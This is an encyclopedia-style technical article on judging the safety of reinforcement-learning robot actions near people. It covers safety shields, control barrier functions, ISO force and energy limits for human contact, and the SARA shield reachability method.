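# Action safety and risk evaluation for reinforcement-learning robots near people

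## The task of scoring a robot's action near a person

Action evaluation in robotics is the task of judging, before or while a robot moves, whether the movement could harm someone nearby. It matters most for robots that learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. An engineer cannot set a limit on each step of a trained neural network, as they could with a hand-written motion program, because the network has no readable steps and its next movement depends on the current camera and joint-sensor readings. Developers therefore often put a separate component between the network and the motors. This component scores each proposed movement and changes or stops it if the score is bad.

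Suppose a robot arm is clearing cups from a table while a person sitting opposite reaches for the sugar. The state is the situation at one instant, which here includes the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the positions of the cups, and the position and speed of the person's hand. The action is what the robot does next, such as holding a set of joint speeds for a tenth of a second. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. The reward is a number that the robot receives after each action in training, such as one point for each cup that reaches the tray, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. A candidate action is one that the policy has output but the arm has not yet carried out. An action evaluator is any component that scores a candidate action, or one in progress, for safety or risk.

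The reward in this example depends on the number of cups and not on the person's hand, so a policy that sweeps through the space where the person is reaching earns as much as one that waits, and probably more, because it is faster. In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) observe that most reinforcement learning methods maximise reward without any safety constraint. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) describes a household example in which a robot arm reaches the dish it was sent for, but its forearm knocks over a glass on the way. The task still counts as complete, although the same contact could injure a person nearby.

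Subtracting points for collisions helps only partly. Suppose a robot earns one point per cup delivered and loses 1,000 points per collision. A fast policy that delivers 10,000 cups and hits one hand ends with 9,000 points and beats a careful policy that delivers 8,000 cups and hits nobody. A large enough penalty would reverse that ranking, but *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists problems that remain however large the penalty is. The reward may omit a detail that the policy then exploits. A policy trained on a correct reward may still fail in situations unlike those in its training. A policy may also learn to act safely but neglect the task.

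### Why the evaluator has to look past the action itself

A robot arm moving at one metre per second towards a hand 20 centimetres away has not yet touched anyone, but if it needs 30 centimetres to stop and the person holds still, contact is already certain. An action that breaks no limit now can lead to states from which no later action can prevent failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. The evaluator must therefore judge the action together with what the robot can still do afterwards. An action is safe if and only if it leaves at least one safe way of continuing.

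In a small, simple world, a computer can work out exactly which actions are safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, shows the procedure for a delivery drone on a grid of cells with buildings and wind. The computer first lists the cells where the drone crashes. It then adds every cell from which the wind can push the drone into a listed cell whatever the drone does, and repeats this step until there are no more cells to add. The remaining cells are safe, and the drone may take an action if every possible outcome is a safe cell. The running time grows in proportion to the number of cells and moves. A robot arm beside a person has continuous positions and speeds, far too many to list, so evaluators for real robots replace the exact list with bounds, predictions or trained estimates.

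In practice the safe continuation is often a single prepared manoeuvre, called the fallback, such as braking or drawing back. A safety shield, or safety filter, combines an evaluator with a fallback and sits between the policy and the motors. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) reviews three such designs and compares them by the set of states in which each does not override the policy. Stopping is the usual fallback for an arm bolted to a table, but it can cause harm in other settings. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that abrupt braking can spill a hot drink, a dropped object can hurt someone, and a robot that freezes mid-motion can lose its balance.

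### Possibility, likelihood and severity

A safety score can answer one of three questions, and two evaluators that both report "safe" may have answered different ones.

One way to score an action is to check whether contact could happen in the worst case, which gives a yes-or-no answer. The evaluator computes every state that the robot or the person could reach within a short time and checks whether the two can meet. Krasowski and colleagues write such a check as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a in state s is verified safe and 0 if it is not. A correct check may reject some safe actions, but it never passes an unsafe one, provided that the model behind it covers everything the real robot and its surroundings can do.

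An evaluator can estimate the probability of contact and compare it with a threshold. Similarly, one version of the drone shield permits an action if, after it, the smallest achievable probability of a crash within a set number of steps is at most ε. But a drone can stay within this limit at every step and still exceed it over the whole flight. The overview article describes a drone that does so by repeatedly taking a mildly risky action, which the shield permits each time because a safe continuation exists. Small risks also accumulate quickly when a robot acts often. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 actions an hour. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in that hour would be about 3.5 per cent.

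Scoring an action includes estimating how bad contact would be. A slow padded arm brushing a sleeve and a gripper pinning a finger against the table are both contacts, but they differ in severity. That severity depends on how the force, pressure and energy of the contact compare with limits that vary by body part.

In machine safety, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a number for only one of them is not a risk score, even if a paper calls it one. Engineers often combine the two using coarse categories instead of multiplying them. One example is the risk graph in ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. According to Certifico, engineers using the graph judge whether the injury would be slight and normally reversible or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. These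 judgments determine the reliability level, from a to e, that the protective function must meet.

### When the check takes place and what follows a bad score

Most evaluators in this field assess a candidate action before the robot executes it. They have to finish within the control cycle, which lasts a few hundredths of a second or less on many robots. If a check takes half a second, the hand position it used is half a second old by the time it finishes. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that evaluators need a sufficiently fresh estimate of the state and a feasible alternative to offer.

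Other evaluators assess an action while it is in progress. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) distinguishes between monitors that use measurements already taken to detect a violation and predictive monitors, which forecast one. A force sensor that halts the arm after a touch is the first kind, so it can limit an injury but cannot prevent the contact.

An evaluator can also run during training, when the policy still produces poor actions. This protects people and equipment if the training is on a real robot, and it changes what the policy learns. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes methods that train a policy with the filter in place and penalise it for each correction, so that it needs fewer corrections later. A filter that is too strict during training keeps the policy from exploring actions it needs to find a good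 solution.

After a bad score the system has several possible responses:

- Replacement discards the candidate action and substitutes one already verified as safe, commonly the fallback.
- Projection searches for the safe action closest to the candidate. In symbols, it picks the action â that minimises the distance to a, subject to φ(s, â) = 1.
- Slowing down keeps the path and changes the timing, which leaves the person more time to move away and lowers the energy of any contact.
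- Stopping brings the arm to rest and, in many systems, holds it there until the way is clear.

If the policy proposes to move forward and to the left, and the person's hand is in front, replacement might stop the arm, while projection might remove the forward part and let the leftward part through. Projection disturbs the task less, but it requires a description of the whole safe set and an optimisation in every cycle. Replacement needs only one safe action, and Krasowski and colleagues regard a prepared failsafe action as the only feasible option in complex, time-critical situations. They compared replacement, projection and masking, which lets the policy choose only from verified actions. All three kept the system safe across five learning algorithms on an inverted pendulum and a simulated two-dimensional quadrotor, and replacement performed best on average. Neither test involved a person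 or an arm, and only three of the 47 studies in their survey dealt with robotic manipulation, so the ranking is weak evidence about robots that share a table with people.

### The barrier condition

The control barrier function is the most common way to carry out projection in a moving system. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe states by a function h that is zero or positive in them and negative elsewhere. For the arm at the table, h might be the gap between gripper and hand minus a required clearance of 20 centimetres. The condition is

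dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. (In the general form α is any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) The condition lets the margin shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out. At h = 0 the margin may not shrink at all, so a robot that starts in a safe state and always meets the condition stays in one.

If α is 2 per second, the gripper and hand may approach each other at up to 1.4 metres per second when the margin is 0.7 metres, and at up to 0.2 when it is 0.1 metres. The person's own movement counts towards this limit. Suppose the margin is 0.4 metres, so the limit is 0.8 metres per second. If the hand comes forward at 0.5 and the policy proposes to advance the gripper at 0.6, the filter cuts the gripper's speed to 0.3. If the margin then falls to 0.1 metres and the hand keeps coming at the same speed, the gripper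 must retreat at 0.3 metres per second. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command nearest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition, and for many robots this problem is simple enough to solve in every control cycle.

The proof that the robot stays safe assumes that some available action always satisfies the condition. An arm with weak motors, or with a wall behind it, may be unable to retreat at 0.3 metres per second. Krasowski and colleagues also note that a suitable h is hard to find when obstacles move, as people do.

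### Two kinds of error

An evaluator can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is when it allows an action that causes harm or breaks a safety limit. A needless intervention is when it blocks or changes an action that would have been harmless. If the evaluator gives a graded score, someone must choose the threshold at which it intervenes, and adjusting that threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

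In an invented example, an evaluator scores 1,000 candidate actions from 0 (no risk) to 1, and 20 of them would lead to harm.

| Invented example: block if the score exceeds | Harmful actions blocked | False acceptances | Needless interventions | Harmless actions passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 970 |
| 0.20 | 17 | 3 | 60 | 920 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1 | 240 | 740 |

Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.05 cuts false acceptances from eight to one but raises needless interventions from 10 to 240. At 0.05, the strictest setting, the robot interferes with about a quarter of its harmless actions, and only 19 of its 259 interventions stop a harmful one. Reported error rates also depend on the denominator. One false acceptance is 0.1 per cent of all actions but 5 per cent of the harmful ones, and an evaluator that accepted every action, including the harmful ones, would still be 98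 per cent accurate on this set.

The drone experiments in the overview article show the same trade-off in simulation. In each cell the wind had a 5 per cent chance of pushing the drone off course, and the shield allowed a crash risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over 20 steps. Lower limits led to fewer violations. With the limit at zero, the drone took a long way round the buildings and earned less reward. With either of the looser limits, it flew between the buildings, kept slightly farther from them than an unshielded drone, and learned faster and earned more than it did without a shield. A crash risk of a few per cent may be acceptable for a package, but the acceptable risk near a person is far lower, and meeting it means giving up more reward.

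### The industrial rules

Before learned policies arrived, factories had already settled on ways to evaluate a robot's actions, including speed and separation monitoring and power and force limiting. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot may move only while it is far enough from the person to stop before contact, so the score is a distance that depends on the speeds of the robot and the person. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but the system keeps force and pressure below limits for the human body. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the limits differ between constrained contact, in which a hand or other body part is clamped and cannot move away, and unconstrained contact, in which the robot only pushes it.

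ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, now covers both modes. New editions of its two parts appeared in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the complete application, including the tool, workpiece and task program, and incorporates most of an earlier specification on collaborative robots, ISO/TS 15066. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be validated as collaborative; even a gentle arm can be dangerous when it holds a knife. The annex on separation distance is binding, while the annex on contact limits is only informative. The standard applies to workplaces with adult workers and excludes household use, healthcare and service robots to which the public has access, so it doesn't cover many of the robots for which researchers now train policies. IBF Solutions reports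 that the European Union listed the new editions as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, which means that manufacturers who follow them are presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standards cover.

The standard also sets how reliable a protective function must be. The measure is PFH_D, the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that leaves the function unable to work. ISO 13849-1 divides PFH_D values into performance levels, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the range for level d as one in ten million to one in a million per hour. Part 2 sets level d as the default for a protective stop and for the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 millimetres per second. At the upper end of the range, a dangerous failure would occur on average about once in 114 years of continuous running. The values along a chain add up, so the total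 for a camera, an evaluator and a brake must stay within the limit.

Engineers calculate PFH_D from the failure rates of components and the share of faults that self-tests detect. The calculation does not count the errors of a neural network that misjudges a hand while running on faultless hardware. If such a network were nevertheless held to fewer than one dangerous mistake in a million hours, then at ten judgements a second it could make no more than about 3 such mistakes in every 100 billion judgements. A test on a few thousand recorded actions cannot establish a rate that low.

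## Force and energy limits for contact with the human body

An evaluator based on power and force limiting has to predict how severe a contact would be before it happens. It calculates the speed of each link from the proposed joint speeds and the arm's geometry. It then uses a formula to convert the speed of the link nearest the person into a peak force on the body part it might hit, and compares that force with that part's limit.

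Most developers take the formula and the limits from the 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the new ISO 10218-2 keeps both unchanged.

### Phases and types of contact

The specification treats the first half second of a collision, the impact itself, as the transient phase, and any continued pressing by the robot after that as the quasi-static phase. Tissue tolerates a brief blow better than steady pressure, so the transient limits are twice the quasi-static ones for every body part except the skull, forehead and face, where the two are equal. The limits for a hand are 140 newtons under steady pressure, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and 280 newtons in an impact.

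In unconstrained contact, the body part recoils, so the quasi-static phase is negligible. In constrained contact, the body part is trapped, for example against a table or between two links of the arm. Constrained contact also begins with a transient phase, and a robot that springs back quickly can strike a trapped hand without pressing on it for as long as half a second. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, which determines during operation whether each possible contact would be constrained or unconstrained.

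### From speed to force

The specification models a collision as a robot of mass m_R, moving at speed v, hitting a stationary body part of mass m_H. It treats the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k.

A spring under force F is compressed by F/k and stores the energy

E = F² / (2k)

To find how much energy goes into the spring, consider the moment of greatest compression, when robot and body part move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed is v · m_R / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy of the two masses is then lower than the robot's energy before the impact, and the spring holds the difference:

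E = ½ μ v², where μ = 1 / (1/m_H + 1/m_R)

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. Setting the two expressions for E equal gives the predicted force, and solving for v gives the permitted speed:

F = v · √(μk) and v_max = F_max / √(μk)

Suppose the cup-clearing arm has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and moves at 1 metre per second towards the person's hand. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the ISO/TS 15066 values for the hand, a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. With these values, the reduced mass is 0.57 kilograms and the predicted force is 206 newtons. Only 0.28 of the arm's 5 joules of kinetic energy goes into the tissue, because the light hand is soon pushed up to the arm's speed. The permitted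 speed is 1.36 metres per second under the transient limit of 280 newtons and 0.68 metres per second under the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons.

A trapped hand cannot recoil, which the model represents by making m_H infinite, so that μ equals the robot's full 10 kilograms. All 5 joules then go into the tissue, the predicted force rises to 866 newtons, and the permitted speed at 140 newtons falls to 0.16 metres per second. The ordinary formula gave 0.68 metres per second at the same lower force limit, which is too fast for a trapped hand because the formula assumes a hand that can recoil. Zanella and colleagues make this criticism of the specification, which lowers the force limit for quasi-static contact but does not change the masses. They find the largest gaps for the neck, hands and arms.

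The table applies the same calculation to other body parts, again for an effective robot mass of 10 kilograms.

| Body part | Quasi-static limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permitted speed if free, transient limit (m/s) | Permitted speed if trapped, quasi-static limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
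| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 40 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.16 |

Of the five body parts, the hand has the highest permitted robot speed when it is free and the second lowest when it is trapped. An evaluator that classifies a trapped hand as free would let the robot arm move at more than eight times the permitted speed.

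The effective mass of a body part can be greater than its actual mass. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification uses 2 kilograms because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For a thigh, it uses 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because someone standing on a leg cannot pull it back.

An evaluator that cannot identify which body part is at risk must apply the limits for the face. For a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a speed limit of about 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is also possible. An evaluator that could recognise an arm or torso that is free to move could let the robot move more than ten times as fast.

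The check has to come before contact because the force peaks so quickly. In the model's example, it peaks about 4 milliseconds after first touch on the free hand and about 18 milliseconds after on the trapped hand. Thumm and colleagues report a reaction time of up to 100 milliseconds for their own contact response, in line with other recent methods. A robot that stops when it detects a collision can therefore shorten the quasi-static phase, but the first peak has already passed by then.

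The speed in the formula is the relative speed of robot and person, so a person can exceed the limit even when the robot is stationary. A hand that strikes the stationary arm at 1.6 metres per second, a standard design value for how fast people approach machines, would experience a force of about 330 newtons. Thumm and colleagues, like most who work on power and force limiting, assume that people do not actively move into a harmful contact.

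### Pain experiments on volunteers

The force limits come mainly from a study at the University of Mainz. The researchers pressed on 29 body sites of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. They pressed slowly, so the experiment measured only quasi-static contact. The limits for impacts are twice as high because of a separate scaling factor, for which Zanella and colleagues cite older biomechanical work.

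Pain thresholds vary between people as well as between body sites. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2024) gives a range of 100 to 300 newtons per square centimetre for the human arm alone. Thumm and colleagues conclude that later pain studies seem to confirm the standard's limits for blunt, constrained contact, although the results vary widely. According to the specification, its values are based on limited data and open to revision. Some newer experiments measure pain in actual impacts, and others distinguish the onset of pain from the most pain a person can bear.

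The Mainz results apply to healthy adults pressed slowly with a blunt object. They do not show where injury begins, and they provide little evidence about children or frail older people, who would also be near a household robot.

The permitted force also depends on the contact area, because force is pressure times area. The tabulated forces assume an area of at most one square centimetre. If the pressure limit stays fixed, doubling the area doubles both the permitted force and the permitted speed. A tool that touches the skin over a tenth of a square centimetre would have to move at a tenth of the speed permitted for one square centimetre.

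### Tests of skin damage from edged tools

Researchers cannot injure volunteers to find out when skin breaks, so they use animal tissue. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) reports 351 tests on pig dew claws and 117 on chicken drumsticks as substitutes for the human hand. The experimenters struck constrained samples with tetrahedral, wedge-shaped and sheet-shaped impactors and recorded the injuries by impactor curvature, mass and speed. According to Thumm and colleagues, the results show that the standard's limits are too high to prevent skin damage from sharp or edged objects.

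A companion study, *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* (2024), used two pendulums, one modelling the robot and the other a human hand and arm that could swing away on impact, with pig feet as the tissue. Critical skin injuries appeared only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than in the constrained tests, and the likelihood of injury differed between samples representing fingers and those representing the back of the hand.

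Thumm and colleagues combined the two sets of results with the standard's values for blunt contact to set limits on the robot's kinetic energy. These are their limits for the hand:

| Shape of the robot part | Trapped hand (J) | Free hand (J) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 |

The limits allow a wedge to strike a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt surface. The blunt limit marks the onset of pain, whereas the wedge limit marks damage to the skin, so the two are not directly comparable.

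The animal tests give repeatable data on when skin breaks at a known mass and speed. Because they use dead tissue, they cannot show pain, swelling or healing. Applying the results to people also assumes that human skin behaves like a pig's dew claw. Thumm and colleagues explicitly make this assumption, and they also apply the hand's limits for sharp shapes to the lower arm.

### Half the robot's mass or its reflected mass

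The formula uses a single mass for the robot, even though the robot has many moving links. The specification calculates this mass as the payload plus half the total mass of the moving parts. The alternative is the reflected mass, which is the inertia a person would feel when pushing on the robot at one point in one direction.

Its calculation follows a push through the arm. A force of one newton at the contact point, in the direction u, produces turning forces at the joints. These accelerate the joints by amounts that depend on the arm's inertia, and the accelerating joints move the contact point. Dividing the force by the point's acceleration along u gives the reflected mass:

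m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and M is the inertia matrix of the arm in its current posture.

Reflected mass depends strongly on the direction of the push. For example, a uniform 6-kilogram rod hinged at one end has a reflected mass of 2 kilograms when pushed sideways at its tip. When pushed along its length towards the hinge, it cannot move, so its reflected mass is infinite. The half-mass rule gives 3 kilograms in both cases, which is too high for the first and far too low for the second. A robot arm has more joints, but it also becomes very hard to move in one direction when it is nearly straight.

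Critics of the rule mostly complain that it makes robots too slow. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, argue that it often greatly overestimates the robot's effective mass. Zanella and colleagues computed permitted speeds for the Franka arm in postures across its workspace. Using half the robot's mass instead of its reflected mass cut the average permitted speed for free contact to 57 per cent of the reflected-mass value for the chest, but only to 90 per cent for the hand. The robot's mass hardly affects the result for a free hand because the hand is so light that it largely determines the reduced mass.

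Rustler and colleagues compared the half-mass rule with the reflected mass on a UR10e, an industrial arm, which they covered with pressure-sensitive pads. Their program predicted the collision force for each pad 25 times a second and made the pad more sensitive when the predicted force was high. In trials where the robot had one collision and stopped on contact, the task took an average of 8.04 seconds with the half-mass rule and 7.28 seconds with the reflected mass. They assumed that the person could move away.

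The half-mass rule is practical because it needs neither a contact direction nor an accurate inertia matrix, and Benzi and colleagues note that such a matrix is not always available. However, Zanella and colleagues point out that the rule permits too much speed in postures where the reflected mass exceeds the half-mass value.

Benzi and colleagues also object that the specification is too strict in assuming a perfectly inelastic collision, in which the robot and body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the same formula follows without this assumption. The force peaks at greatest compression, before any rebound, so a rebound does not affect the limit.

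A different approach is to limit the robot's energy directly. In simulation, Benzi and colleagues used a virtual energy tank, which is a running total in the controller of the energy available for movement. Every movement draws from the tank, and when it runs low, the controller scales back the commanded force. Zanella and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a reinforcement-learning agent learned to complete its task within an energy budget, which can hold during training as well as afterwards. They caution that setting the limit to the energy the tissue can store means assuming every contact is constrained, which slows the robot when the person is free to move. They also caution that a robot within its energy limit can still release that energy suddenly enough to be dangerous.

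### Different readings of the specification

The specification defines transient and quasi-static contact in one place by whether the body part can recoil, and in another also by how long the force lasts. When a robot hits a trapped hand and springs back within half a second, the contact doesn't fully fit the definition of either type. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, worked out what different readings of this case would permit.

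The speed limit for a UR10e that traps a hand depends on how the assessor treats the contact. If the assessor classes it as transient because it is short, the limit is about 1.25 metres per second using the standard hand mass of 0.6 kilograms, or about 0.28 metres per second if the trapped hand is treated as immovable. The tabulated values give slightly higher limits of 1.36 and 0.31 metres per second. If the assessor classes the contact as quasi-static, they have to measure the force, because the specification has no force formula for that case.

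Kirschner and colleagues then tested four commercial arms against a force-measuring device that imitated a trapped hand, at two positions in each arm's workspace. They did not test the highest speeds because they expected forces above the device's 500-newton limit. At the lower speeds, the formula predicted 280 newtons, but the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, and five of the eight exceeded the prediction. Using the reflected mass in the formula did not prevent this. The Franka arm's reflected mass was 2.9 kilograms, compared with 5.5 under the half-mass rule. The lower value allowed a higher speed, and the measured forces were 413 and 347 newtons. For a person's back, the formula mostly predicted more force than the device measured.

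One likely reason is that the model treats the robot as a coasting mass, whereas in a real clamping contact the motors keep pushing until the controller detects the collision and brakes. Kirschner and colleagues argue that a usable model would have to include the robot's contact sensitivity and braking distance, and they recommend using maps of measured forces instead. Sami Haddadin, a co-author, declared that he held shares in Franka Emika, which made one of the four arms.

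However, measurement is slow. Finding a permitted speed for one contact position and one body part took about 0.87 hours, so three positions and two body parts would take more than five hours. An engineer can do this for a fixed program that repeats the same path, but a learned policy can reach the same cup by a different path each time, and no list of contact positions covers every path.

The wording has since improved. According to Thumm and colleagues, the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2 defines contact as either constrained or unconstrained.

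### Whether 0.25 metres per second is slow enough

Thumm and colleagues read that final draft as treating any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. They dispute this for heavy robots and sharp tools.

The specification's model supports the rule for a free hand and a blunt robot. However heavy the robot is, the reduced mass cannot exceed the hand's 0.6 kilograms, so the force at 0.25 metres per second stays below about 53 newtons. If the hand is trapped, the predicted force passes 140 newtons once the robot's effective mass exceeds 4.2 kilograms, and 280 newtons once it exceeds about 17 kilograms. The face is at risk even without clamping. At the same speed, a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms would strike it with about 120 newtons, nearly twice the limit of 65 newtons.

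The tests by Kirschner and colleagues suggest that the model underestimates the force here. The Techman TM5, one of the four robot arms they tested, produced 427 newtons on the simulated trapped hand at 0.28 metres per second. If force falls in proportion to speed, it would still produce about 380 newtons at 0.25 metres per second.

Even a light robot can carry too much energy if it holds an edged tool. An effective mass of 3 kilograms at this speed carries 0.09 joules, more than four times the limit that Thumm and colleagues set for an edge against a trapped hand. In the rule's defense, the specification was written for blunt contact and tells designers to avoid sharp contact altogether. A factory can often do so by covering an edge or changing a gripper, but those measures don't work for a robot that is supposed to cut vegetables or hand over scissors.

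### Pain or injury as the limit

Risk assessment involves estimating how severe the harm would be, and Kirschner and colleagues note that the onset of pain does not measure severity. Pain onset is also subjective, and it does not measure how safe people feel near the robot. Injury thresholds are based on objective signs, such as a broken bone, and vary less between people.

Zanella and colleagues argue that basing contact limits on pain is more cautious than basing them on injury. Pain normally begins before even mild injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should also stay below the injury threshold. Injury data come largely from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, and they cover severe damage much better than bruises and scrapes. A limit based on skull fractures, for example, would permit many lesser injuries.

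This defence is convincing for blunt contact. For edges, it depends on measuring pain with the same edge, because a force that causes no pain through a flat pad can cut the skin through a blade. The tests on pig tissue are evidence of this difference. Neither kind of limit covers repeated or prolonged contact well, such as when a person and a robot carry a table together and strain builds up over an hour.

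### The safe motion unit

In 2012 Haddadin and colleagues proposed an evaluator that uses injury data directly instead of converting a pain limit into a speed. Their safe motion unit uses a database of collision tests that links an impactor's mass, speed and shape to the injury it causes. In each control cycle, the unit takes the point on the robot that might hit the person and finds the contact normal, the direction perpendicular to the surfaces where they would meet. It computes the reflected mass along that direction, looks up the highest speed permitted for that mass in the database, and slows the robot to that speed if necessary.

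The lookup avoids the spring model and its uncertain stiffness, and it can hold separate entries for a blunt elbow joint and a screwdriver. It requires an accurate database and advance knowledge of where the contact will occur and in which direction. Thumm and colleagues regard the second requirement as its main weakness. The method also assumes that the person stands still. When someone reaches across the table, the hand can turn or change course within a fraction of a second, which changes the contact normal. If the reflected mass along the actual direction is four times the computed value, the collision carries four times the expected energy.

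A later proposal replaces the reflected mass along one direction with the average over all directions, so the robot doesn't need to predict the contact normal. Thumm and colleagues object that an average gives no guarantee for any particular collision. If the average is 4 kilograms but the hand meets the arm in a direction where the reflected mass is 8 kilograms, a speed chosen from the average to meet an energy limit would be about 40 per cent too high.

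## SARA shield, which checks each action against everything the person could do

Contact limits set how hard a robot may touch a person. To apply them without constantly slowing the robot, an evaluator must also work out when contact is possible. SARA shield, a safety shield from the Technical University of Munich, does this geometrically. In every control cycle, it computes the reachable sets of the robot and the person, meaning all the states each could occupy within a given time under stated limits. It then checks whether the two could meet before the robot stops.

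*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) presents the first version of SARA shield, which stops a robot arm before any contact. The later version by Thumm and colleagues lets the arm touch a person if the arm's energy is low enough.

### One control cycle

In the 2022 version the policy chooses an action five times a second. The action is a goal posture for the arm, with each joint at most 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from its present angle. The shield runs 250 times a second, so it makes about 50 checks while the robot carries out a single action. A cycle goes as follows:

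1. When a new goal arrives, a trajectory planner works out an intended trajectory from the arm's current posture to the goal.
2. The shield takes the next 4 milliseconds of that trajectory and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to a full stop.
3. It encloses the movement of each robot link in a capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends. It draws another capsule around everywhere that each body part could get to in the same time.
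4. It tests every pair of robot and human capsules for overlap, up to the moment when the arm is at rest.
5. If no pair overlaps, the arm executes the 4-millisecond step. If any pair does, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The braking manoeuvre follows the intended path and changes only the timing, so the arm does not swing to one side. It also uses the motors much harder than normal motion does. Under the braking limits that Thumm and Althoff chose, a joint turning at 2 radians per second stops in about 0.23 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds under the limits for ordinary movement.

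The robot's capsules fit closely because the shield computes them from the robot's planned motion. The person's motion is not known in advance, so the shield allows for each body part moving in any direction at up to a maximum speed. With a maximum of 1.6 metres per second, a forearm capsule with a radius of 5 centimetres grows to a radius of 21 centimetres after 0.1 seconds and 69 centimetres after 0.4 seconds. Later versions divide the plan into short intervals and compare the robot's capsules with the person's within each one. A plan in which the robot's arm leaves a spot within the first 0.1 seconds can then pass the check, even if the person's hand could reach that spot 0.3 seconds later.

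The shield runs much more often than the policy because these capsules grow with time. If it checked each action only once, it would have to allow for another 0.2 seconds of human movement, which is 32 centimetres at 1.6 metres per second. With a check every 4 milliseconds, the extra allowance is under a centimetre. In the 2022 version, a check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop.

### Why the robot always has a safe way out

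The shield verifies only a fraction of a second at a time, but Thumm and Althoff claim safety for an unlimited time. Their induction argument shows that the robot starts with a verified way to stop, and that if it has one in any cycle, it also has one in the next.

The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. In each later cycle, the shield checks a new plan made of one step and a new braking manoeuvre. If the plan passes, the arm takes the step and has the new manoeuvre available afterwards. If the plan fails, the arm follows the previous manoeuvre, which the shield has already verified all the way to a standstill. Either way, the arm has a verified stop, so it never depends on finding a new safe plan in time. While the arm brakes, the shield keeps checking new plans, and the arm resumes its task as soon as one passes.

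The old manoeuvre remains valid even though the person will have moved since the shield verified it, because that check covered every movement the person could make in the meantime.

The induction needs a final state in which the robot can stay safely indefinitely. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated task without such a state. A robot has to drive to the correct button among several, and a button can change from correct to incorrect at the moment of contact. A robot stopped on that button then breaks a rule without moving, so the researchers left the buttons out of the shield. The problem is more serious for robots that must keep their balance.

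### A worked separation distance

For a hand and a gripper moving straight towards each other, the distance needed for a timely stop follows from a short formula. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) and *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) set out the terms of the industrial rule, which are the two speeds, the reaction time, the braking of the robot and the uncertainty of the measured positions. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, the distance is

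S = v_h (T_r + T_b) + v_r T_r + ½ v_r T_b + C

where v_h and v_r are the speeds of the hand and the robot, T_r is the reaction time, T_b is the braking time and C is the allowance for uncertainty.

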